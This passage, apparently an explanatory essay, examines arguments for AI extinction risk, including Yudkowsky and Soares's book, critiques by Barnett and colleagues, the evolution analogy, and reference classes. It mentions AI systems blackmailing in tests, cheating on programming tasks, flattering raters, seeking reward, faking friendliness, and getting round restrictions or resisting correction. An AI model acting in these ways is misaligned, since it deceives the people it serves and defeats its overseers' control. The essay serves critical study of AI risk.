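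That theory comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who set it out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that present training methods shape how an AI behaves without giving its developers control over what it ends up wanting. A superintelligence built this way, they argue, would pursue aims nobody chose and kill everyone as a side effect. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the helpfulness of today's AI systems probably won't carry over to future ones. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

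In September 2026 estimates like this became a political issue. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views. Coxon accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had already estimated 10 to 20%. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited other senators to a briefing.

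Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that a figure such as 15% only sounds like a statement about the world. It contrasts these figures with estimates of things people can observe now, such as how often current alignment techniques fail to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. The engineer's 31% for the bridge did come from known failure rates, and nobody has such rates for superintelligence. But a senator deciding how to vote on the ban needs both the failure rate of today's techniques and a theory of what those failures imply about a far more capable system.

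A figure above 90% also requires confidence about several things. A Lawfare review of the book calls its thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If disaster requires the worse answer to all three, and each of those answers has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of disaster is 51%. To reach 90%, each would need a chance of about 97%. The chance of disaster would be higher if it could happen in several separate ways.

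### Ngo's request for a successful prediction

Yudkowsky's case relies partly on expected utility theory, an account of how a consistent agent makes decisions. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Suppose a dry walk is worth 10 to someone, a soaking is worth 0, and carrying an umbrella lowers the total by 2. If there is a 30% chance of rain, going without the umbrella has an expected utility of $0.7\times10=7$, and taking it has an expected utility of 8, so they should take it. People who choose inconsistently can lose money. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink they started with.

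Yudkowsky thinks that an AI able to solve many new problems will make decisions in roughly this way, whatever it wants. It would therefore look for ways around anything that blocked its plans, including people trying to change its aims.

In a written debate in 2021, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked Yudkowsky what successful predictions people had made with the theory. Yudkowsky first offered the Apollo programme as evidence, because humans went to the moon although evolution had shaped them to run around the savanna. Ngo replied that he was asking for predictions. Yudkowsky answered that there aren't many, because people have usually already noticed, in a shallower way, whatever the deep theory predicts. He gave the example of evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy sex. He said this impresses nobody because everybody already knew it, even though without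 natural selection there might just as well have been creatures that longed to roll down hills.

Ngo accepted that fitting old data counts in a theory's favour. But he worried that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know, and he thought falsifiable predictions were almost the only reliable protection. He also found it strange that a theory could make such strong claims about things nobody can verify yet and give no new insight into things people can. Yudkowsky replied that it makes the same kind of claim about both. For example, if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. Ngo said that any theory could make the same kind of claim about both. Yudkowsky answered that this was true only if somebody derived the prediction wrongly. Ngo pointed out that they were arguing about whether Yudkowsky had derived his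 own predictions correctly.

Yudkowsky is right that old observations can be good evidence, and most of the evidence for evolution consists of them. But how strongly an observation supports a theory depends on the rival theory. The pleasure of sex is good evidence for natural selection if the rival theory is that desires are random. The fact that people want things and look for ways to get them is poor evidence for expected utility theory, because common sense and every other account of human behaviour also imply it.

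Yudkowsky also said that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general problem-solving to learn from. Ngo thought this made it worse that the theory had made no successful predictions about either. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone lost in a forest who has to guess which way is north and shouldn't be as confident as someone with a map. That seems sensible, but "upward of 90%" seems too confident for someone without a map. In the same conversation, he put the chance that some unforeseen "miracle" would save humanity at less than 10%.

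Expected utility theory does have less obvious implications. A bacterium can often turn one substance into another by one route and back again by a second route. Running both at once wastes energy, so a bacterium that uses its resources well should shut one of them down. More generally, every substance in the cell should have a value, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Some cells do run wasteful loops, for example to produce heat. The theory implies that each such loop has some benefit, so repeated failure to find one after a thorough search would count against the theory. This is the kind of prediction Ngo wanted. But even if it succeeded, it would concern organisms that natural selection has been refining for billions of years, so it would provide little evidence about a recently trained neural network.

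### Testing Yudkowsky's own prediction

Yudkowsky did make an advance prediction about AI. He said that a large neural network trained until it solves many new problems will tend to give weights to features of outcomes and to the possible ways events could unfold. By default, he said, it will roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans.

Mazeika and colleagues tested something close to this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce the answers. Such a set fitted the larger models' choices better than the smaller models'. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

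This probably supports the prediction only a little. A model that has to choose between two options will pick one even if it has no preference, and its choice may depend on the wording or the order of the options. Choosing between sentences also differs from dividing real resources between plans. Another explanation is that language models learn to imitate people, whose stated preferences are fairly consistent. A better test would give an AI system a budget and a long task, and check whether the same utilities predict how it spends the money.

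Even a clear success would not test the frightening claim, that a superintelligence would end up with aims nobody would have chosen. Expected utility theory describes how an agent pursues its aims, whatever they are. A doctor trying to end malaria and a terrorist trying to poison a reservoir may both maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky therefore needs a separate argument about a superintelligence's aims, which he and Soares base largely on an analogy with human evolution.

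Some of Yudkowsky's other expectations have already proved wrong. In an earlier dispute with the economist Robin Hanson, he focused on the possibility that an AI would become powerful by improving itself, and didn't foresee how far developers would get by using much more computing power. He told Ngo that his argument about self-improvement was still correct, but something else had happened first. Ngo replied that the argument depended on an unstated premise that nothing else would make it less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed that he should have stated it. Ngo thought the argument from expected utility to extinction needed a similar premise.

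Yudkowsky also remarked that he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. Several companies now sell rides in driverless cars. The remark may have been partly a joke, and it depended on how fast AI would advance, which a theory about an AI's aims doesn't predict. Still, it is one of the few statements in the debate that anybody could check within five years.

### The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable

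In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a harsher version of Ngo's complaint. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they open the essay by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world. They would have a lot to lose if governments acted on Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, which is a good reason to check their argument but not to dismiss it.

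Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory of how training works that has some support from existing AI systems, and don't demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems. They complain that the main chapter on misalignment in Yudkowsky and Soares's book spends about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 on an invented AI company, and cites almost no experiments. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee how easy it would be to make language models friendly, and then said that their theory had been compatible with such models all along.

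Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix, which lists six kinds of bad behaviour by existing AI systems, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and antisemitic outbursts. They say these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour, including Hitler's antisemitism, is distinctly human. They think the list is better evidence that AI systems pick up human drives, good and bad, from what people have written.

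That answer is weak too, because people have done almost every bad thing an AI system could do with words, so a theory of human drives can explain nearly any misbehaviour. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI systems act in alien ways when given strange inputs designed to confuse them. But they set this aside because they see no reason to expect anyone to choose a superintelligence's inputs that way. The cases would be a fair test only if both sides said beforehand which behaviour counts as alien and in what circumstances.

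The theory is technically falsifiable because it rules out a world in which someone has built a superintelligence with present methods and people are still alive to study it. But as with the engineer's bridge, the decisive test comes too late. A defender of the theory could also explain away a friendly superintelligence by saying that its builders had used different methods, so Yudkowsky and Soares would need to specify in advance which methods the theory covers.

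Some of the theory's defenders reply that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If an optimistic theory and a pessimistic one make the same predictions until somebody builds a superintelligence, no earlier observation can favour either, so Barnett and colleagues can't hold the lack of a test against the pessimists alone. The pessimistic theory can still be testable against a different rival. People who expected superintelligence this century disagreed with those who thought AI would never amount to much, and the progress of AI has favoured the first group. But that progress doesn't help decide between Yudkowsky and an optimist who also expected AI to become very capable.

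This is close to Sober's method of testing theories in pairs, which is a good way to think about evidence. It differs from Popper's falsifiability, which can apply to a claim but not to its denial, as with the claim that no element is missing between nitrogen and oxygen. The reply also assumes that the two theories agree about present AI systems, which Barnett and colleagues deny. They think the pessimistic theory most naturally predicts that people would by now have caught AI systems plotting to kill everyone.

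### How much friendly behaviour should count

Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is very weak evidence of an AI's aims, because companies train the AI until it behaves that way. Many aims could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and most would turn out badly if a very powerful system pursued them.

Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. One could argue that most possible reasons for sharing cookies aren't generous, but without specific evidence of a plot, the suspicion is absurd. The comparison relies on the fact that people have shared food at work countless times and almost nobody has died of it, so the prior probability of poison is tiny. There is no such record for superintelligence, and whether to start with a low or high probability is part of the dispute.

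Suppose, then, that someone starts at even odds between the pessimistic theory and an optimistic rival. The rival gives friendly behaviour in present models a probability of 0.95. The result depends on what the pessimistic theory implies:

| Probability of friendly behaviour on the pessimistic theory | Belief in that theory if models are friendly | Belief if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
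| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.91 |

In the first row, friendly behaviour is almost worthless as evidence, since it lowers belief in the theory only from 0.5 to $0.90/(0.90+0.95)$, or about 0.49. In the second, it lowers belief to about a third. The two sides disagree about which row correctly describes the theory.

The last column also matters, because someone who uses the first row when a model behaves well can't switch to the second when another model resorts to blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to doing this when they call good behaviour weak evidence and then say that six kinds of bad behaviour are just what the theory predicts. The two views can be consistent, because a rare observation can be stronger evidence than a common one. In the first row, an unfriendly model doubles the odds in favour of the theory and a friendly one reduces them by only about 5%. But then bad behaviour supports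 the theory only modestly, and a long run of good behaviour should slowly count against it. It is hard to say how slowly, because a million friendly conversations with one model amount to far fewer than a million independent cases.

The starting point can matter more than the choice of row. In the second row, seeing friendly models lowers a starting probability of 90% to about 83% and one of 5% to about 3%. People with these two starting points may agree on everything the theory implies about present models and still vote differently on Sanders's ban.

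*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, explains why a pessimist might choose the first row. On this view, an AI's alien drives lead to catastrophe only when the system becomes more powerful or meets very unfamiliar inputs. Carlsmith takes the concern seriously but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AI systems of intermediate ability.

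Those intermediate systems might provide a better test. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a line between the time before AI can kill everyone and the time after, and stress that developers can test their ideas only before it. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line will be that sharp. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but couldn't take over the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar stage. Some of those systems could successfully resist control in some situations, and if present methods usually produce hidden, hostile aims, at least a few should try. A pessimist can answer that a clever system would wait until it was sure of winning, but the more patient AI systems are assumed to be, the closer the pessimist's theory comes to predicting the same behaviour as its rival.

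### Predicting the end without the path

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a long story about an AI that wipes out humanity. The book's online *Resources for Part II* say the story isn't a prediction and that the future could go in many other ways. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the outcome but much less confident about how it would happen.

A theory can credibly predict an outcome without predicting when or how it will happen. For example, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is $0.5^{60}$, or about one in a billion billion. Chemists can often predict what a reaction will produce without being able to follow the steps in between. Similarly, we can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without predicting the moves.

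But in each of these examples, people are confident about the outcome because of repeated tests. Physicists measured the half-life using other atoms, and the chess champion has a record of beating people. The chess example also assumes that the two players are opponents and that only one can win. The theory has to show that a superintelligence and humanity would be in that position.

People who can predict an outcome can usually predict something about the path to it. An astronomer who says that an asteroid will hit the earth next year should be able to say where it will appear in the sky next month. Climate scientists who forecast the average temperature in 2100 also forecast the average for 2040, although they can't forecast the weather on any day in either year. It is unreasonable to demand that Yudkowsky and Soares predict which company will lead in 2028 or what its models will be able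 to do, but it seems fair to ask for predictions about the process they describe. For example, if training gives AI systems aims that only happen to coincide with helpfulness, their behaviour in unfamiliar situations should depart further from what developers intended as the systems become more capable. If it came steadily closer instead, the theory should lose support, even if nobody could say exactly how much.

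### Why a formal model may not settle it

A mathematical model might seem a better way to judge the argument if experiments come too late and stories prove nothing. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask what such a model would need to contain. They examine the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme, but they take no position on whether AI will cause extinction.

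They explain their method with a rocket. Alice has built one and pointed it at the moon, and Bob says it will miss because the moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model can test Bob's argument without being good enough to predict where the rocket will land, but it has to include the rocket's direction, the length of the journey, and the moon's movement and size. A model with a stationary moon couldn't test the argument, however precise it was. The moon's size matters because the moon travels about one kilometre a second and has a radius of about 1,700 kilometres, so a rocket aimed at its centre will miss unless it arrives within half an hour.

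The argument about AI has four steps. First, people can't specify everything they value, because ideas like "happiness" and "human" are hard to define exactly. Second, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to take apart its surroundings for resources. Third, taking this to the extreme kills people, who depend on those surroundings. Fourth, restrictions on the AI's actions will fail if it is powerful enough. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade someone to act for it, build a second robot without those orders, or rub out the chalk.

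A model that could test these steps would have to let each of them succeed or fail:

- It can't treat human values as basic ingredients. A model in which the AI chooses between two buttons, "help" and "harm", assumes away the first step.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything.
- Human extinction must be a possible outcome.
- There must be some way round restrictions. For example, the model could contain people who respond flexibly to what the AI does, or let the AI copy itself.

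The model's designers must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. Chess, for example, is a poor model of a medieval war. For a rigorous proof, experts would also have to find a strategy for the AI and show that it is the best or close to it. They can do this for some versions of poker and for simple decision problems, but those contain nothing like people or resources. The real world has everything on the list, but nobody can work out the best strategy in it. Each item makes a model harder to solve, so there may be no model that is both rich enough to test the argument and simple enough for a proof.

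Experiments could replace proofs, but they might require ever more powerful AI, which would increase the danger if the danger is real. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction from AI could be "invisible" to existing scientific methods whether or not the risk is real. If so, failing to prove the risk would be poor evidence that AI is safe, just as failing to find rivals to a physical theory after a superficial search is poor evidence for that theory.

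Their conclusion is tentative and applies only to an AI that can pursue its goal without limit, which may be impossible to build. They also allow that researchers might split the argument into independent parts and study each with a manageable model. A programmer could, for example, build a small world to find out when an agent that can copy itself gets around a rule against leaving a room. But the parts are difficult to put back together. In one model the robot may be unable to rub out the chalk, and in another it may be unable to build a helper, but in the real world it could persuade someone to bring it a cloth.

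## Evolution as a guide to how trained AI systems turn out

There are no earlier superintelligences to study, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue from human evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, yet it produced humans, who want friendship, music and ice cream, and who often use contraception. Companies train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they like, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar mismatch between what is rewarded and what the systems end up wanting.

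*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia, makes fun of this argument. Doomimir promises empirical evidence that present methods will fail, then offers human evolution, though Simplicia had expected evidence about AI. But the curled tails of mice were evidence about pain relief in people because the same receptors caused both. Evolution could likewise provide some evidence about AI if evolution and training produce motives in the same way.

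### How each process works

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, starts with squirrels. Squirrels with an urge to hide nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so the urge spread. In principle, a squirrel could instead hide nuts because it wanted descendants and knew it would need food in January, but only if it had a brain that understood winter, food and mating. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive many winters without such a brain. The urge evolved more easily, though it works badly. In a few studies, squirrels failed to recover upwards of 70% of the nuts they hid.

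Human tastes have a similar history. Sweet food was usually nourishing for our ancestors, so genes that made sugar taste pleasant became more common. People later learned to make food much sweeter than anything in nature, and they still like it even though it harms them.

Gradient descent works on a neural network, which is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. A program measures the network's error on some examples. It then works out, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the parameter that way:

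$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is a parameter, $L$ the error and $\eta$ the step size. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single parameter and should output 6 when given 2. With the parameter at 1, it outputs 2. If $L$ is the squared error and $\eta$ is 0.1, the first step moves the parameter to 2.6 and the output to 5.2. The second moves them to 2.92 and 5.84.

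Developers of large language models do this with billions of parameters. They first train a model to predict text, then to give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly.

Biologists have a similar equation for evolution, which holds under some simplifying assumptions:

$$\Delta\bar z=G\,\frac{\partial \ln\bar W}{\partial\bar z}$$

The average value $\bar z$ of an inherited trait changes in the direction that raises average fitness $\bar W$, and changes faster when there is more inherited variation $G$. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, uses this kind of similarity to gradient descent to argue that training corresponds to evolution. In his view, learning corresponds to what a finished model picks up from the text a user gives it. But the equation applies to beak length as well as to instincts, so nobody can use it to predict which motives will result.

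Sorting the features as Hesse did for other analogies gives this table:

| | Natural selection and humans (source) | Gradient descent and AI systems (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Selection depends on what animals do, whatever their motives | Training depends on what the network produces, whatever its motives |
| Shared | Nobody designed the brain | Nobody designs the network's inner workings |
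| Different | Selection changes only the genome | Each step can change every parameter |
| Different | Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness | Language models learn about human values from text |
| Different | Nobody supervised the process | Developers choose the data, test the results and retrain |
| Undecided | Humans want many things besides descendants | Nobody knows how far a superintelligence's aims would differ from the intended ones |
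| Undecided | New technology led people to act against their genetic interests | Nobody knows whether more power would have a similar effect |

### The genome objection

Barnett and colleagues think the first difference ruins the analogy. Natural selection can influence behaviour only through the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, while a brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing even one bit for each connection would take about 17,000 times as much space as the genome provides, so genes can't specify what a brain will learn and can only set up a brain that learns for itself.

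Barnett and colleagues compare this to training a procedure that then trains a neural network. It would be no surprise if the network ended up with strange habits, because nobody adjusted it directly. But that doesn't mean a network will have strange habits when developers adjust it directly, using data they have chosen.

They think learning within a human life is a closer match to AI training than evolution is, because it, like training, changes the connections that control behaviour. It also supports a more optimistic forecast, that training will produce what it aims for. For example, someone who grows up in a culture where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

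Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, had already argued in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) that human learning is a better analogy. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he added that the ice cream example is inaccurate, because people who love ice cream today learned from the start in a world that had it. They didn't learn to eat on the savanna and then move to a city. Pope compares ancestral and modern humans to two networks trained on different data, which tell us little about how a single trained network would behave in a new situation. He is right about what the brain learns, but the inborn liking for sugar spread in one environment and now operates in another.

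### Pope's exploding cars

Pope argued mainly against the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when AI systems suddenly become far more capable and the methods for keeping their aims aligned with human aims stop working. Supporters of this prediction had cited how quickly humans went from stone tools to spacecraft.

Pope attributed the speed to culture. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Nearly everything most animals learn dies with them. Once humans could teach their children, some of what they learned survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope argued that AI development had no comparable waste to remove.

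Pope compared evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns, who fitted landmines as hubcaps. Their cars sometimes exploded, but the only lesson for other manufacturers was not to use landmines. He thinks we should stop citing an outcome of evolution in forecasts of AI progress if we know what caused it and that cause is absent from AI development.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, since the exact mechanism is rarely the same. Pope answered that he had meant two particular kinds of argument, the one for a sharp left turn and attempts to rescue evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI.

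Pope's principle is sound, and close to Norton's view that an analogy is only as strong as the fact that supports it. But applying it requires knowing every important cause. The car example works because anyone can see the landmines. The two-level process may be only one reason why humans don't want what natural selection favoured, and the other reasons may also apply to AI training.

Pope also conceded that progress could become very fast in another way, if AI systems took over much of AI research. This has started to happen, since AI systems now write most of the leading companies' code.

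### Replies to the genome objection

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the genome makes a difference, but argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that this difference makes AI more dangerous. Looking friendly helped our ancestors survive, but a few genes can't contain a complete guide to faking friendship, so the simpler solution was people who really are friendly, at least some of the time. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so it could produce a system that talks like a friend without being one, just as a model can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

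This is a good reason not to expect AI systems to turn out like people, but it doesn't make the original analogy sound. The small genome also helps explain why humans don't simply want descendants. A few genes can make sugar pleasant, but connecting pleasure to the number of one's great-grandchildren is much harder. Gradient descent doesn't have this limit, which removes one reason to expect real kindness and one reason to expect misdirected aims, and nobody knows which matters more.

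A commenter on a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues replied differently, arguing that developers can change every parameter but don't choose each one's value. They choose a measure of error and a rule for reducing it, and both would easily fit into DNA. That is true, but developers also choose the training data, which would not fit. Still, the commenter is right that adjusting every parameter is not the same as controlling the system's goals.

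The more serious problem is that precise adjustment helps only if developers reward the right thing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the training data don't clearly separate "do what is helpful" from "do what makes people say you were helpful". Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers. In 980 pairs, the more helpful answer is also the more flattering one. In the other 20, the raters choose the more flattering answer 15 times. A model that aims to help will agree with the raters 985 times, and one that aims to flatter will agree 995 times. Finer control over the parameters would make the flattering model more likely.

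This argument can be made without evolution. Another comment on the repost describes a simulated bicycle from 1998. Its designers rewarded a program for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. The program did what its designers rewarded, whereas humans use contraception even though natural selection never favoured having fewer descendants. A developer can fix the bicycle problem by changing the reward, but a problem like contraception appears only when circumstances change, which may be too late to fix it.

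In a line-by-line reply to the Mechanize essay, S.K. challenges the moneylending example by arguing that upbringing has been much less successful at preventing sex outside marriage. But Barnett and colleagues were talking about what people consider immoral, and many people who had sex outside marriage probably agreed that it was wrong. Upbringing seems to shape opinions more reliably than conduct when it competes with a strong inborn desire. The two sides also disagree about whether training on human text gives an AI system anything like such a desire.

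### What connects the signal to the motive

To test an analogy, we have to ask what connects the known features to the inferred one in the source. For human motives, the connection has four steps:

1. Selection acted on behaviour, whatever the motive behind it.
2. In the ancestral environment, several motives would have led to much the same behaviour.
3. The motives that spread were those that genes could easily build.
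4. People later acquired technology that made those motives lead to different behaviour.

The first step also applies to AI. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, some people expect powerful AI systems to want reward, others expect a mixture of habits, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each group can justify its forecast with the same argument, that a system with those motives would behave in ways that training favours.

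The second step only partly applies to AI systems. Natural selection couldn't select against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that developers can invent unfamiliar situations and train AI systems on them. This helps only if developers think of the right situations.

The third step is the most doubtful. A model that has read millions of books already has a concept of helpfulness, so helpfulness may be an easy aim for training to produce. But the model can also learn what raters like and how training works. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers the possibility that AI systems will want reward itself, or whatever else causes training to favour them. This aim is simple because the system doesn't need to work out how scoring well would serve some other goal. Such an outcome would be as if humans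 had ended up wanting descendants above all, which is the opposite of what the evolution analogy suggests.

Whether the fourth step applies depends on supervision. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, imagines a designer called Ev who gives humans their inborn rewards. As *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* tells the story, she then leaves for 100,000 years. She returns to find people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. A developer who checks a system every week can correct the kinds of surprises Ev missed, but loses that advantage if the system can act unchecked for long periods or prevent correction.

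Selection also appears to have produced a motive that somebody wanted in at least one case. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing the tamest in each generation. After about six generations, some cubs whined for human attention and licked the experimenters. Belyaev's team could influence the foxes' behaviour only through their genes, yet they bred animals that seemed to want human company. The experiment did not test whether that wish would last if the foxes became powerful.

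People disagree about how far humans ended up from what evolution selected for. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts humans as a success, because there are now so many of us, and notes how much the old nobility cared about bloodlines. But a process can produce the result it selects for through creatures that don't want that result. Humans multiplied for as long as their desires led to children, and birth rates fell once contraception let people satisfy those desires without having children.

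The analogy therefore shows that selecting for behaviour *can* produce a highly capable creature that wants something else. It doesn't show how often this happens, how large the gap would be after gradient descent, or whether the resulting aims would be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares say that any method of growing a superintelligence is likely to run into complications, including methods with no parallel in biology. That may be true, but then a probability "upward of 90%" needs support from something other than evolution.

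### Opposite forecasts

Human learning also gives some reasons for concern. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part, which resembles a neural network, and a mostly inborn steering part, which supplies goals and rewards. Byrnes prefers to compare AI training with learning in a lifetime, but he doesn't conclude that people get what they train for. A commenter on Pope's 2022 essay asked what human learning aims at. If it aims at what parents teach, the results are mixed, and if it aims at reward, people don't simply pursue that, since many avoid heroin because they know how rewarding it is.

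Suppose, for illustration, that evolution suggests a 90% chance of serious misalignment (a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and human learning suggests 20%. Someone who gives evolution a weight of 0.2 and learning 0.8 gets $0.2\times90\%+0.8\times20\%=34\%$. With the weights reversed, the answer is 76%. As with the ultimatum game, most of the disagreement is about the similarity function, the rule that sets the weights.

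Experiments could settle some of this. Researchers could train one group of small networks directly and, for a second group, adjust only a short set of instructions for how each network learns, with every network starting afresh, as brains do. If the second group ended up much further from the intended aims, that would support Barnett and colleagues' objection. If both groups drifted equally far, the genome would matter less than they think.

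The researchers would have to find out what the networks were aiming at, which is harder than recording what they do. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes this point about AI systems that cheat to get a high score. The cheating might come from a wish for reward, a wish to appear successful, a jumble of habits, or a longer plan. To tell these causes apart, researchers need situations in which each would lead to a different action.

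Theories of training could also replace the analogies. *Physics of RL*, which presents toy models of how reward-seeking emerges, suggests in its discussion that training on many different tasks may favour habits that are useful in all of them, such as thinking about what earns reward. If so, reward-seeking should become more common as tasks become more varied, provided that what a system learns on one task carries over to others. This prediction is more specific than any that evolution or childhood suggests.

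### Whether extinction has a reference class

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would object to both the 34% and the 76%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody can justify a probability of extinction from AI well enough for a government to act on it.

Most estimates of risk come from a reference class, a set of similar past events. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from accidents involving similar drivers. For extinction from AI, people have suggested the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. An estimate can also come from a well-tested theory, but there is no such theory for AI. Astronomers have never seen an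 asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can estimate the risk from physics and thousands of small impacts.

That leaves personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median expert forecaster gave 0.38%. A good record on other questions doesn't show whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. With one common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably which is better.

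Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, answers that many serious risks lack a clear reference class. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, but governments still have to judge whether a conflict might turn nuclear. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the site's users put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February, while some newspaper articles were still saying it wouldn't happen.

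This shows that forecasts can be useful without an obvious reference class. But countries had invaded their neighbours before, news about the troops kept arriving, and everyone soon learned whether the forecasts were right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's near-term effects, which people can check in the same way.

Hickman's better argument is that stating probabilities as numbers shows how people would respond to new evidence. Her example is a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that cuts off power across the United States for a day at 1%. She imagines the sceptic raising the chance of extinction to one in a thousand if the attack happens. Bayes' theorem allows at most one in 10,000, because an event with a 1% chance of happening can raise another probability at most 100-fold. The mistake would have stayed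 hidden if the chances had been described only as "very unlikely".

The problem may be that there are too many reference classes rather than none. Freitas-Groff (2023) chose and combined them in various ways and got starting probabilities of human extinction by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The estimated share of humanity's present resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%.

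Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, a judgement that itself has no reference class. A reader commented on their essay that a policy should also work if the risk is high. If Freitas-Groff's range is roughly right, a policy that meets this standard would still be sensible at a risk of 1 in 6.

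## Present AI models as stand-ins for more capable ones

Researchers can experiment on present AI models, whereas they cannot rerun human evolution. Present models are also closer stand-ins for a superintelligence than humans or squirrels are, at least if companies keep building new models with roughly the same methods. But a more capable system may differ from present models in the respect that would make it dangerous.

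Biologists have a milder version of this problem when they use model organisms, such as the mouse and the fruit fly, to learn about people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), one common reason for extrapolating from one species to another is shared ancestry. For example, mice and people inherited their opioid receptors from a common ancestor, which is why Schaumann's mice were a useful guide to people.

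The encyclopedia questions whether neural networks can stand in for animals in this way, because the two share no evolutionary history and scientists only partly understand how the networks work. History is less of a problem when one AI model stands in for another, since successive models often share a design, training methods and much of the text they learn from, but scientists still only partly understand how these models work.

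### Producing a failure on purpose

*Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) proposed borrowing a method from biology. Researchers would deliberately produce a feared failure in a present model, such as behaving well in training and badly afterwards, then look for its causes and test remedies. One advantage is that they know the failure is there. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that when misalignment arises naturally, people often can't tell whether a model really has it, and other causes are hard to rule out.

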